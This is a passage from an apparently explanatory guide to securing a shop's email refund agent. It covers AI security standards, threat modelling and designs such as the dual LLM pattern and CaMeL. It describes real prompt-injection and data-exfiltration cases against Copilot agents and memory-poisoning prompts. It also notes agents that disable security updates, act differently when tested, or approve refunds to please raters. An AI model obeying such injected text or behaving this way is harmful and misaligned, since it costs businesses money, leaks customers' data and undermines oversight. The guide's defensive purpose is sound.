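The third check may be impossible if the shop rents its model and the supplier can replace it without notice. The shop needs a contract that gives it advance warning or lets it stay on a fixed version, so it has to consider this requirement before choosing a supplier.

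The agent could still be easy to fool even if all three checks pass, since 50 hostile emails are a small sample of what attackers might send. But the checks give the auditor specific tests that a system can fail, which the original wording often does not. ETSI has written a separate specification for assessing whether a system conforms to the standard.

### NIST's guidance and its unfinished parts

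Three sets of NIST guidance are especially relevant to securing an AI system, but only SP 800-218A, published in 2024, is finished. It adds AI practices to NIST's general framework for secure software development. Much of it covers model development, so it is more useful to the shop's model supplier than to the shop.

The second is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025. The draft covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, examples for the first area include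 customer service, so the draft is relevant to the refund agent.

The draft also gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3, and commenters asked what the numbers meant. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) set out four options for discussion in April 2026: refine the three levels, add a fourth, replace the scale, or drop priorities. The replacement scale would measure how much AI changes ordinary security practice. In NIST's sample, managing the identities and passwords of AI systems has priority 1 on the existing scale and "Minimal" on the replacement. A team that sorted its work by these labels would do this task first under the existing scale but might leave it until last under the replacement.

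NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026. In November 2026, the page for the profile, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

The third set is the most detailed. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular situation. NIST is preparing overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

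A draft outline by NIST (2026) shows how this works for predictive AI. NIST starts with its own list of attacks on AI and matches each attack to controls in the catalogue. It then notes which controls an organisation should already have and adapts the others. The draft applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to models and data pipelines as well as to users and services.

The work is behind schedule. NIST planned to publish a draft of the first overlay by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. When NIST last updated its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, the page gave the project's new name but still offered only the January outline. NIST plans to publish the overlay for agents last, and intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

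The shop therefore can't yet use the part written for systems like its own. Even when it is available, that part may not suit a small business, because NIST assumes an organisation already has a security programme and has put in place the catalogue's controls for moderate-impact systems. A bank that has done both should find the overlays much easier to adopt than an unfamiliar standard.

### Lists of threats, and Google's framework

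OWASP's best-known AI publication is its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a list of the main security risks in software built on language models. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 edition, and excessive agency is sixth. Each entry has examples and suggested defences. OWASP also runs the AI Exchange, a longer free guide to threats and controls. Both suit the shop well, since they describe the attacks that ETSI's provisions leave out. The Top 10 is only a starting point, because a serious threat to one system may be too uncommon to make the list. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques used against AI, goes into more detail.

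ISO/IEC 27090 does a similar job in the international standards system, offering guidance on security threats to AI systems and how to deal with them. Because it is guidance, companies can't be certified to it as they can to ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. ISO normally charges for its standards, while OWASP's lists and ETSI's standard are free to download.

Google published its Secure AI Framework, or SAIF, in 2023. Its six broad elements include extending existing security measures to AI and bringing AI into an organisation's monitoring for attacks. SAIF helps a company plan its overall approach but is too general to settle how the refund agent should work. Adkins and Venables (2024), in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, call SAIF "just the first step" and present CoSAI as the next one.

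### What CoSAI does

CoSAI began on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum. Its main founding sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal, according to OASIS Open (2024). Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz also sponsored it from the start. It was set up to give all developers "the guidance and tools they need" to build secure-by-design AI systems, using shared open-source methods.

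CoSAI divides its work into four workstreams, the last of which it added after the launch:

- The supply chain workstream extends existing ways of recording how software was made to cover models and data.
- The defenders workstream advises security teams on where to invest as attackers' AI improves.
- The risk governance workstream is developing a checklist and scorecard that companies can use to assess their AI products.
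- The agent workstream develops secure designs for AI systems that act through tools.

Anyone may contribute after signing a licence agreement, and contributors with no link to a sponsor can become maintainers, who review proposed changes. A governing board approves official publications, with one vote for each sponsor and one for the technical committee. Outsiders can therefore do much of the drafting but have little say in the final decision. Several sponsors sell AI models or security products, which gives them expertise but also a reason to prefer advice that suits those products. This is a good reason to compare the published advice with advice from other sources, though it is not evidence of bias.

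The coalition had more than 45 partner organisations by July 2025, according to CoSAI (2025). Its two main recent publications were a set of principles for secure agents and a paper on preparing the people who defend AI systems. It also maintains the CoSAI Risk Map, a framework for identifying risks to AI systems.

These numbers don't measure how many developers use CoSAI's work. Activity on GitHub, where CoSAI keeps its files, is one weak sign of use. Users there can "star" a project to bookmark it or "fork" it to make their own copy.

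| Workstream | Stars, July 2026 | Forks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 54 | 10 |
| Defenders | 63 | 36 |
| Risk governance | 34 | 5 |
| Agents | 120 | 40 |

This is a small following compared with popular open-source tools, which often have tens of thousands of GitHub stars. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a security manager can read a paper and change company policy without using GitHub. A star also doesn't show that anyone used the advice.

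References in other organisations' standards are slightly better evidence. ETSI lists 25 documents as useful background to its standard, including some from Google, Cisco, Amazon and OWASP, but none from CoSAI. Timing probably explains much of this, because ETSI published its first version three months before CoSAI's anniversary announcement, and most of the documents it cites date from 2024 or earlier. In that announcement, CoSAI counts its partners and publications. It could settle the matter by instead publishing examples of systems that developers changed because of its advice, with the results of test attacks before and after the changes.

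### The documents compared

| Document | Author | Openness | Binding? | Level of detail | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's publications | CoSAI | Free; anyone can contribute, sponsors hold nearly all votes | No | Papers and tools on particular topics | No outside check |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Free to read; changes need ETSI's permission | No | 13 principles with numbered provisions, few thresholds | Against ETSI's assessment specification |
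| SP 800-218A | NIST | Free; public comment | No | Development practices | Usually self-assessment |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | NIST | Free; public comment | No | Security outcomes with links to controls | Usually self-assessment |
| Control overlays (outline) | NIST | Free; public comment | No | Individual controls | NIST's existing assessment procedures |
| SAIF | Google | Free; Google decides | No | Broad elements | Self-assessment |
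| OWASP's lists | OWASP volunteers | Free; anyone can contribute | No | Threats with suggested defences | No outside check |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Usually paid; national standards bodies take part | No | Guidance on threats | No certificate |
| AI Act, Article 15 | European Union | Free to read | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Broad duties | Assessment before sale, then regulators |
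| Cyber Resilience Act | European Union | Free to read | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | List of essential requirements | Assessment by the manufacturer or an outside body, then regulators |

ETSI's copyright notice forbids changes to its text without written permission, so its standard is not a fully open-source methodology. This hardly matters to a team that only wants to follow the standard, but it matters more to someone who wants to publish an adapted version, such as one for small online shops.

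Calling a standard "not binding" can also be misleading, because a contract can make it binding. For example, a large retailer's contract could require the company that supplies its refund agent to follow EN 304 223, even though no law requires it.

### Whether there are too many frameworks

When CoSAI started, OASIS Open said that developers faced "a patchwork of guidelines and standards which are often inconsistent and siloed". CoSAI's own publications have since added to that patchwork, and so has a newer coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which describes its plans in *AI security has to be built in the open*.

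A team can waste time where frameworks and standards overlap. If a customer asks for evidence against ETSI's standard and an insurer wants it against NIST's profile, the team may describe the same safeguard twice in different terms. Participants in NIST's January 2026 workshop raised the need for consistent AI terms (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*).

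The publishers map their documents to one another. ETSI lists related documents under most of its 13 principles, including OWASP's AI Exchange under ten of them. But it cites whole publications, so readers still have to find the relevant passage. NIST's mapping is more precise. In a sample from its profile, NIST links the outcome on managing identities and credentials to 14 numbered controls in its catalogue, one defence in MITRE ATLAS and a section of the AI Exchange. This would save a team considerable work, though the profile is still a draft and the links may change.

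A mapping of this kind shows that two passages concern the same subject, but not that following one satisfies the other. Suppose the shop follows NIST's advice on identities by giving its agent a separate account, so that staff can trace every action the agent takes. If that account can also open the payroll files, the shop has still broken ETSI's rule on permissions.

Under Article 12 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets that Act's security requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer has to show in its declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. It then doesn't have to prove the same thing twice, which the voluntary mappings don't guarantee.

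The documents overlap, but they mostly agree, and nearly all of them recommend least privilege, testing, and keeping track of components. Their gaps and delays cause the shop more trouble than the overlap does, and another general framework would not fix them. ETSI's provisions don't mention prompt injection, NIST hasn't published its overlay for agents, and Europe has no harmonised standard for AI cybersecurity.

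For the refund agent, the team could reasonably start with the ETSI requirements that match the shop's roles, then use OWASP's list to add threats those requirements leave out. CoSAI's principles for agents can help with the design. The NIST catalogue is worth the effort mainly if the shop or a major customer already uses it. The team should record which edition of each document it followed, since several are likely to change within the agent's first year.

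## Writing a threat model before anything is built

A threat model is most useful before anything is built, because the team can then remove a risky permission by not building it. So far the shop has only a proposal for its agent, which would handle 2,000 customer emails a day. The shop has a good reason to want it, since at five minutes an email the same work would take people about 167 hours a day, or 21 full-time staff.

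The team first decides whether the task needs an agent. It then diagrams how data moves through the system and marks where trusted and untrusted material meet. Next, it lists what to protect and who might attack it, chooses controls, and records the remaining risk.

### Whether the task needs an agent

Many of the 2,000 emails may not need a language model. Customers who want to know where a parcel is could use a tracking page. A web form could ask for an order number and pay refunds under fixed rules that customers can't argue their way around, such as up to $50 for any parcel more than ten days late. Before deciding, the team should sort a week of email by type to see how much is left for an agent. Suppose the team does this and still wants the agent to read every email, since customers will keep sending them whatever forms the shop provides.

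In May 2026, agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents. Read strictly, it would rule out the shop's plan. The Australian edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, asks organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes.

Many organisations already use agents for more than the low-risk, non-sensitive tasks that the agencies recommend. The guidance notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, write that AI platforms now carry out business processes, decision-making and customer-facing services. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the consulting firm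 McKinsey set up a customer service agent that any incoming email could trigger. None of these sources gives the number of agents in use, but the tasks they describe do not seem low-risk.

The agencies urge caution because security practices, tests and standards for agents are immature. Until these improve, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containing and reversing mistakes over efficiency. But they set no threshold for "low-risk", and much of their guidance concerns agents that do riskier work. For example, it requires a person to approve high-impact actions.

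The risk of a refund agent also depends on its tools. An agent that can return at most $100 to the card that paid for the order is much less dangerous than one that can send any sum to any account. Either way, the shop would depart from the agencies' advice, so it should record why and who made the decision.

### Drawing the data flows

The team draws each movement of data between the parts of the system. For the refund agent, the main ones are:

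1. The mail server passes a customer's email to the agent software.
2. The agent software combines the email with the shop's standing instructions and sends both to the rented model.
3. The model outputs a request for the customer's account, and the lookup tool returns the name, address and orders.
4. The model outputs a request for a refund, and the refund tool tells the payment provider to pay.
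5. The agent software emails a reply and logs what happened.

Next, the team marks everything an outsider could have written. The email is the obvious case, and it is mixed with the shop's instructions in step 2. The customer database in step 3 is easier to overlook because it belongs to the shop, but customers typed some of its contents, such as delivery notes. A fraudster could put an instruction in a delivery note today and send a harmless-looking email next week. Google's *Focus on Agents* describes this mixing of instructions and surrounding data as a primary security challenge for agents.

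Once the model has read any outside text, the team should treat the model's requests as untrusted too. This puts a second boundary between the model and its tools, in steps 3 and 4.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why that boundary matters. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts of a system that must work correctly even under attack. If the shop relies on the model to refuse bad refunds, the model is one of those parts, even though it can respond differently to the same email each time. The refund tool is ordinary software that can apply the same rule every time, so most of the shop's controls belong in the tools.

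### What to protect, and from whom

The shop's most obvious assets are its money and its customers' personal data. The team should also list the agent's passwords and keys, its standing instructions, and the logs that investigators would need after an attack. The shop's email address is also an asset, since customers are likely to trust a fraudulent message sent from it.

For each attacker, the team notes what that person wants and can already do:

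- A dishonest customer has a real account and a real order, and wants money back without returning anything.
- A fraud group has hundreds of accounts, so it can try many messages and reuse any that work.
- A data thief has no account but can send email.
- Someone who has broken into a supplier can change a tool that the agent uses.
- An employee may be able to change the agent's instructions or raise its refund limit.

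An attacker may need very little to steal data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant already in use at many companies. A single crafted email could make Copilot leak internal data to an outsider, without the victim clicking on anything.

### The refund agent's threats

The team can now work through the diagram, asking what each attacker could do at each step. Every threat gets a control and one owner, who has to make sure the control exists and works.

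| Threat | Entry point | Consequence | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden instructions trigger a false refund | Customer email | The shop loses money | The refund tool checks the order and pays only the original card; staff approve anything over $100 | Payments lead |
| 2. An email makes the agent reveal other people's records | Customer email | Personal data leaks | The lookup tool returns only the account of the customer who has logged in | Database lead |
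| 3. A fraudster poses as a customer | Forged sender address | The agent discusses or changes someone else's order | Customers log in before the agent opens their account | Login team lead |
| 4. Instructions wait in a stored record | Delivery notes and other free text | An attack starts days later from a harmless email | The lookup tool leaves out free text that the agent doesn't need | Database lead |
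| 5. An attacker plants false information in the agent's memory | Notes kept between emails | The agent makes wrong decisions for weeks | The agent keeps no notes from one customer to the next | Agent developer |
| 6. An attacker takes over an outside tool | Parcel-tracking connector | The attacker gains whatever access the connector has | The connector has its own account and can't reach refunds | Purchasing lead |
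| 7. Someone floods the agent with long emails | Mail server | Model bills rise and customers wait | The mail server limits messages and length per sender | Operations lead |
| 8. The agent pays wrongly without any attack | Ordinary email | The shop loses money or treats customers unfairly | Daily refund limit; staff check a sample of refunds | Customer service manager |

Threat 3 also reflects a lesson Zenity Labs draws from its work, that not just anyone should be able to trigger an agent. The shop can't follow this completely, because the agent's job is to answer email from the public. But it can let the agent answer general questions from any address and require a login for everything else.

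The shop can test its list against the five groups of risk in the agencies' guidance.

- *Privilege risks* come from giving an agent more access than it needs.
- *Design and configuration risks* include untested outside components and permission checks that run only once, at start-up.
- *Behaviour risks* cover agents that act in unexpected ways, whether or not an attacker is involved.
- *Structural risks* arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world, through which one failure can spread.
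- *Accountability risks* arise when nobody can work out why an agent did something or who is responsible.

None of the eight threats is about accountability, so the team should add a ninth, in which a customer disputes a refund and nobody can reconstruct the agent's decision. The agent developer could address it by logging the email, the model version and each tool request.

The guidance illustrates privilege risks with an invented company whose agent handles procurement. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. The attack triggers no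 alarms, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act for them.

In another scenario, closer to the shop example, an agent that sorts support tickets includes an outside scheduling component with broad access. An attacker takes over the component and, because the agent reuses old permission checks, can use sensitive account functions. From there the attacker reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

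Both stories are hypothetical, so the shop can't use them to estimate how likely such attacks are. But they show why threat 6 deserves attention even though a parcel-tracking connector seems harmless.

### Looking for missing threats

A team relying only on its own ideas will probably miss some threats. Three free resources can help, each with a different part of the job.

#### The CoSAI Risk Map

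The Risk Map is useful for finding which controls apply to a part of the system and who is responsible for them. Google included it in a donation to the coalition in September 2025, according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). CoSAI divides the map into components, risks, controls and "personas", which are roles such as model provider or application developer. Each control's entry lists the risks it reduces, the components it applies to and the roles responsible for it.

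The shop might start with the component "tools". One of the linked risks is "rogue actions", which covers a false refund. A control for that risk is "agent permissions", which limits the tools an agent can use and what it can do with them. The control also requires the agent to check what the person making a request is authorized to do, instead of relying on its own broader permissions. The map assigns this control to the agent's provider and the application developer, so the shop should ask its supplier which of the two has implemented it.

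Teams still have to adapt the controls. For example, the map recommends that users approve actions an agent takes on their behalf. This suits a personal assistant, but the shop needs an employee to approve refunds, because a dishonest customer would approve a false one.

CoSAI's explorer for browsing the map doesn't score risks, so the shop has to decide for itself which to tackle first. The map also links its entries to other catalogues, including ATLAS and OWASP's list. CoSAI (2025) calls the method behind the initial links "best-effort", and those links covered only 15 risks and 8 controls.

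#### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is better for finding out what attackers have done. MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. *ATLAS* sorts attacks into 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Each tactic contains techniques, which are ways of achieving that aim.

Each technique has a maturity label. As MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) explains, "feasible" means the technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" techniques have worked in realistic tests, and attackers have used "realized" ones in actual incidents. A team with little time can start with the realized techniques.

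The catalogue's case studies may be even more helpful, because one of them involves an agent much like the shop's. PromptRiskDB reproduces it as *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*. Researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built a customer service agent modelled on McKinsey's. It monitored an inbox and could look up customer records. Using only email, the researchers found out which data and tools the agent had, then got it to send them an entire customer file and every record in the customer database. The shop would be exposed to the same attack if its lookup tool could open any account, so threat 2 belongs near the top of the list.

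Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* describes a similar test, in which researchers at the security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent with dummy customer data. A simple prompt injection exposed several customers' records, including card details, and another changed the price of a trip to $0. The agent could cause a financial loss without a refund tool because it had permission to edit bookings. The shop should therefore check every tool that can change a price or an order, as well as the one that issues refunds.

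Evidence for threat 5 also comes from outside the laboratory. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies designed to plant lasting instructions in AI assistants' memory, such as to recommend that company first. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. They used them for marketing rather than theft, but a fraudster could use the same method.

MITRE also looks for "chokepoints", techniques that many attacks have in common. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how its researchers did this by mapping attackers' steps to ATLAS after incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Blocking a chokepoint stops every attack that depends on it. In the shop's table, threats 1 and 4 both end with the model requesting a refund, a step ATLAS calls "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a strict check in the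 refund tool helps against both.

The number of cases in ATLAS is a poor guide to how common an attack is, because it depends on what victims and researchers choose to publish. Security companies such as Zenity, which helped write the techniques for agents, also have a commercial interest in the problem. The agencies think ATLAS and OWASP's main list concentrate on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. However, Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, with agents as a main focus.

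#### NIST's draft taxonomy

The shop, its supplier and an auditor may all use different names for the same attack. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI is meant to fix this. NIST (2026) released a new draft, SP 2400-102, on 9 November. It focuses on attacks on agents and ways to reduce the harm. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

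Threat 1 arises at the stage of everyday use, after training. The attacker's goal is a refund, the capability needed is sending an email, and the only knowledge needed may be the refund policy on the shop's website. Writing this down helps the team see that keeping the agent's instructions secret would be a weak defence.

The 2025 edition introduced an index of attacks and mitigations. Vassilev, who presented that edition for NIST, said the index would allow precise references and help companies build products that check compliance. The new draft adds a separate index for attacks on agents. The shop could put the index entry beside each threat in its table and require its supplier to use the same references in test reports. The entries may change because comments on the draft are open until 18 December 2026, so ATLAS numbers are the safer choice for a contract for now.

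### Recording the remaining risk

No set of controls will reduce every threat to zero, so the team estimates the remaining risk. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a safeguard that correctly blocks 99% of unauthorised requests, leaving 1% for attackers to exploit. Suppose 10 of the shop's 2,000 daily emails try to obtain a false refund and 1% of those succeed, or about one every ten days. With a limit of $100 per refund, the shop would lose up to about $3,650 a year, far less than it would spend on staff to read every email.

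This average is misleading, though, because a fraud group that finds a successful message will send it from every account it has. With 300 accounts, it could take $30,000 overnight. If genuine refunds come to about $3,000 a day, the shop could cap automatic refunds at $5,000 a day and leave the rest for staff. That would limit the day's loss, although an attacker could use up the limit on purpose and delay everyone else's refunds.

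The record should include the estimate, the assumptions behind it, the person who accepted the risk, and the date. If fraud attempts later rise from 10 a day to 100, the shop will know that its original decision no longer holds.

### How threat models fail

A common mistake is to write the threat model after the design is fixed. Suppose the team discovers just before launch that the customer database can give the agent access to either all accounts or none. Building a narrower lookup tool would delay the launch by two months, so the team adds a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to open only the sender's account. That control works only if the model obeys, and an attacker will try to make it disobey. If the team had drawn the data flows first, it could have included the narrower tool in the original plan.

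Many organisations may not examine their AI tools before using them. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey quoted by Cisco, 66% of organisations expected AI to have the biggest effect on cybersecurity in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. Threat modelling is one such process, so the share that did it was probably no higher than 37%. The survey is nearly two years old and doesn't measure how good the assessments were. Evidence on quality comes mainly from practitioners' experience. The consultancy Thoughtworks says in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat security as a checkbox exercise.

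A threat model can also fail by covering attackers but not the model's own behaviour. The agencies describe an agent that has to keep a system running for as long as possible and disables security updates because they require a restart. The shop could create the same problem by judging its agent on customer ratings, since the easiest way to please a customer is to approve the refund. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during tests, so good test results aren't enough to rule out such behaviour.

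For such cases they recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering that starts with the harm instead of an attacker. The team asks how each action the agent can perform could cause a loss. The agent might issue a refund it shouldn't, fail to issue one it should, issue one before the customer has returned the goods, or issue the same one twice. All of these can happen without malice, and the refund tool can check for at least the last two.

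A good threat model can also go out of date. The invented procurement company let this happen by reviewing permissions only at deployment. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a security assessment holds only for the components, requests and rules it examined, so a change to the trusted parts or their boundary calls for a new one. New attacks can also make a threat model outdated. ATLAS listed 66 techniques in September 2025 and 101 in May 2026, by a count from its data file (MITRE, 2026).

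The shop's team could agree in advance to reopen the threat model whenever the agent gets a new tool, data source or model version, whenever someone wants to raise the refund limit, and after any incident. Suppose that six months after launch, the marketing department asks for the agent to hand out discount codes. The codes are worth money, but unlike refunds they don't go back to the original card, and the refund tool's $100 limit doesn't apply to them.

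## Designing an agent so that a successful attack does little damage

After threat modelling, the shop's team knows which of the agent's tools an attacker would most like to control. The team can protect these tools by making the model harder to fool, either through training or by filtering the email it reads. It can also build the rest of the system so that a fooled model can do little damage.

### A safer model or a safer system

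Developers train a model against prompt injection by showing it many examples of malicious text until it learns to ignore them. A filter is a separate program, often another model, that inspects each email before the agent reads it.

Newer models are much harder to fool. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 tests on each of five models, planting instructions in the data that agents read. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against the later GPT-5.5. They warn against reading too much into the zero, because attackers who adapt to the defence have fooled every frontier model tested at large scale. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded only 2.1% of the time, but it completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions.

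Resistance learned in training may not carry over to new situations either. *AgentDyn* (2026) presents a benchmark with harder attacks and less predictable tasks. It reports that attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, succeeded 9.0% of the time on this benchmark, up from 1.9% on AgentDojo, an older one.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare training a model to always be harmless with trying to write a program that always is. Fifty years of computer security suggest that this approach isn't enough, which is why operating systems also restrict what a faulty program can reach.

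Suppose a filter stops 99 of 100 malicious emails. If the agent can send any sum to any account, the remaining email could empty the shop's payment account. The team therefore lowers the $100 limit in its threat model and lets the agent refund at most $50 in total per order, and only if the order belongs to the sender.

| | No filter | Filter stops 99 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can pay any sum to anyone | No fixed limit on the loss | No fixed limit on the loss |
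| Agent can refund $50 on the sender's own order | At most $5,000 | At most $50 |

With the refund limit in place, the filter still helps by cutting the worst case from $5,000 to $50. But the shop shouldn't rely on the lower figure, because a fraud group will reuse any wording that gets past the filter. The refund limit applies to every email regardless of wording, and the daily cap from the threat model limits the total.

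### CoSAI's three principles for agents

In July 2025, CoSAI published principles for building secure agents. Under these principles, agents should be "human-governed and accountable", "bounded and resilient", and "transparent and verifiable" (CoSAI, 2025). A team building an agent has to translate each phrase into decisions about that agent.

Under human governance, as CoSAI describes it, people set the rules in advance and step in when the risk is high or something unusual happens, rather than approving every action. The shop could forbid the agent to change bank details or its own refund limit, and have an employee review any refund over $50. CoSAI also wants the model's maker, the agent's developer and the business using it to agree on who is accountable for what before anyone selects a model. For the shop, this means settling in the contract who pays if a fault in the supplier's refund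 tool causes a loss.

The team makes the agent bounded by deciding exactly which data, tools and computing resources it can use. The refund agent gets an order lookup and a refund tool, but no web browser. It can make at most five tool requests per email, so a hostile message can't keep it running indefinitely.

Resilience means deciding how the agent should fail. CoSAI's options include halting or falling back to a few predictable functions, and the shop could use both. If the refund tool can't reach the order database, it stops issuing refunds. The agent keeps answering questions about opening hours and passes everything else to staff.

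For transparency, CoSAI recommends detailed, unalterable logs of inputs, plans, tool use and outputs. The shop should store them where the agent has no permission to delete anything. The tool requests are probably the most valuable entries, because they record what the agent did, regardless of the reasons the model gave. CoSAI also recommends checking continuously that the system in use is the one the organisation approved. Each time the agent software starts, it could compare its instructions and model version with an approved list and stop if they differ.

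These principles are sensible, and most are similar to Saltzer and Schroeder's. But they are broad enough that two teams could follow them and build very different agents. In particular, they don't specify how to arrange a model and its tools so that hostile text can't control what the agent does.

### Six patterns and what they give up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six more specific designs. Their strict rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to meet this standard, so each design makes the agent safer by making it less general.

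| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that nobody anticipated |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Changing course because of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't split into small, separate questions |
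| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Planning based on what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Steps the program didn't provide for |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message after turning it into a specific request | Replies that take account of the customer's wording |

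An attacker can still do some harm when the agent's plan is fixed. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. The assistant commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing that manager. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or another recipient, but it can change the text of the email.

Several of the patterns also assume that the person giving the instructions is honest. This is reasonable for an assistant that manages its owner's inbox, since the owner gains nothing by attacking it, but the shop's customers might gain a refund. For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action selector and context minimisation, which also work when the user is the attacker. They describe a customer who asks a chatbot for the price of a car and tries to talk it into a large discount. The system turns the question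 into a database query, then deletes the customer's message so that the model doesn't see the argument for the discount when it writes the reply.

The refund agent could combine these two patterns as follows:

1. A model without tools reads the email and fills in a form with three fields: the type of request, the order number, and the reason. The first and last must come from short lists.
2. Ordinary software checks that the entries are valid and passes them to the lookup or refund tool.
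3. The tool applies the shop's rules and returns a result, such as "refunded $32" or "not eligible".
4. A model that hasn't seen the email writes the reply from that result.

An attacker can still make the first model enter false information in the form. But a dishonest customer could do the same with a form on the website, so the language model adds little risk.

The design also makes the agent less capable. Suppose 80% of the shop's 2,000 daily emails fit the form. People must answer the other 400, which takes about 33 hours a day at five minutes each. That requires roughly four full-time staff, compared with 21 if people answered everything. Some replies will also sound stiff because the model writing them doesn't know, for example, that the customer was upset about a birthday present.

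### How CaMeL works

A form is too restrictive for some jobs, such as an office assistant whose owner might ask for almost anything. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that gives such an agent more freedom by combining the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with labels on data. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) said CaMeL looked like an important advance.

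*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this works. An employee wants an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at three.

1. A *privileged* model reads the employee's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model doesn't see the chat messages.
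3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the messages to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. That model returns an address, and the interpreter stores it as a variable in the program.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. If the program computes a new value from an old one, the labels carry over. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities.
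5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that examines the tool, the values going into it and their labels. It then allows or refuses the call.

The first three steps prevent a chat message from adding an action, such as forwarding the company's files, because the program was complete before any model read the channel. But a chat message could still cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then run as planned and send its message to the wrong person.

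This is why CaMeL needs the labels. A policy can use them to refuse to send messages to an address that came from a channel anyone can write to. For payments, Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that blocks a transfer if untrusted data influenced the recipient or the amount. But both rules also block legitimate actions. If the channel contained Bob's real address, for example, the assistant couldn't use it.

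### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Researchers mostly test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in four settings: office work, banking, Slack and travel. They plant an attacker's instructions in data that the agent will read, then record whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. These attacks don't adapt to the defence, whereas a real attacker's would.

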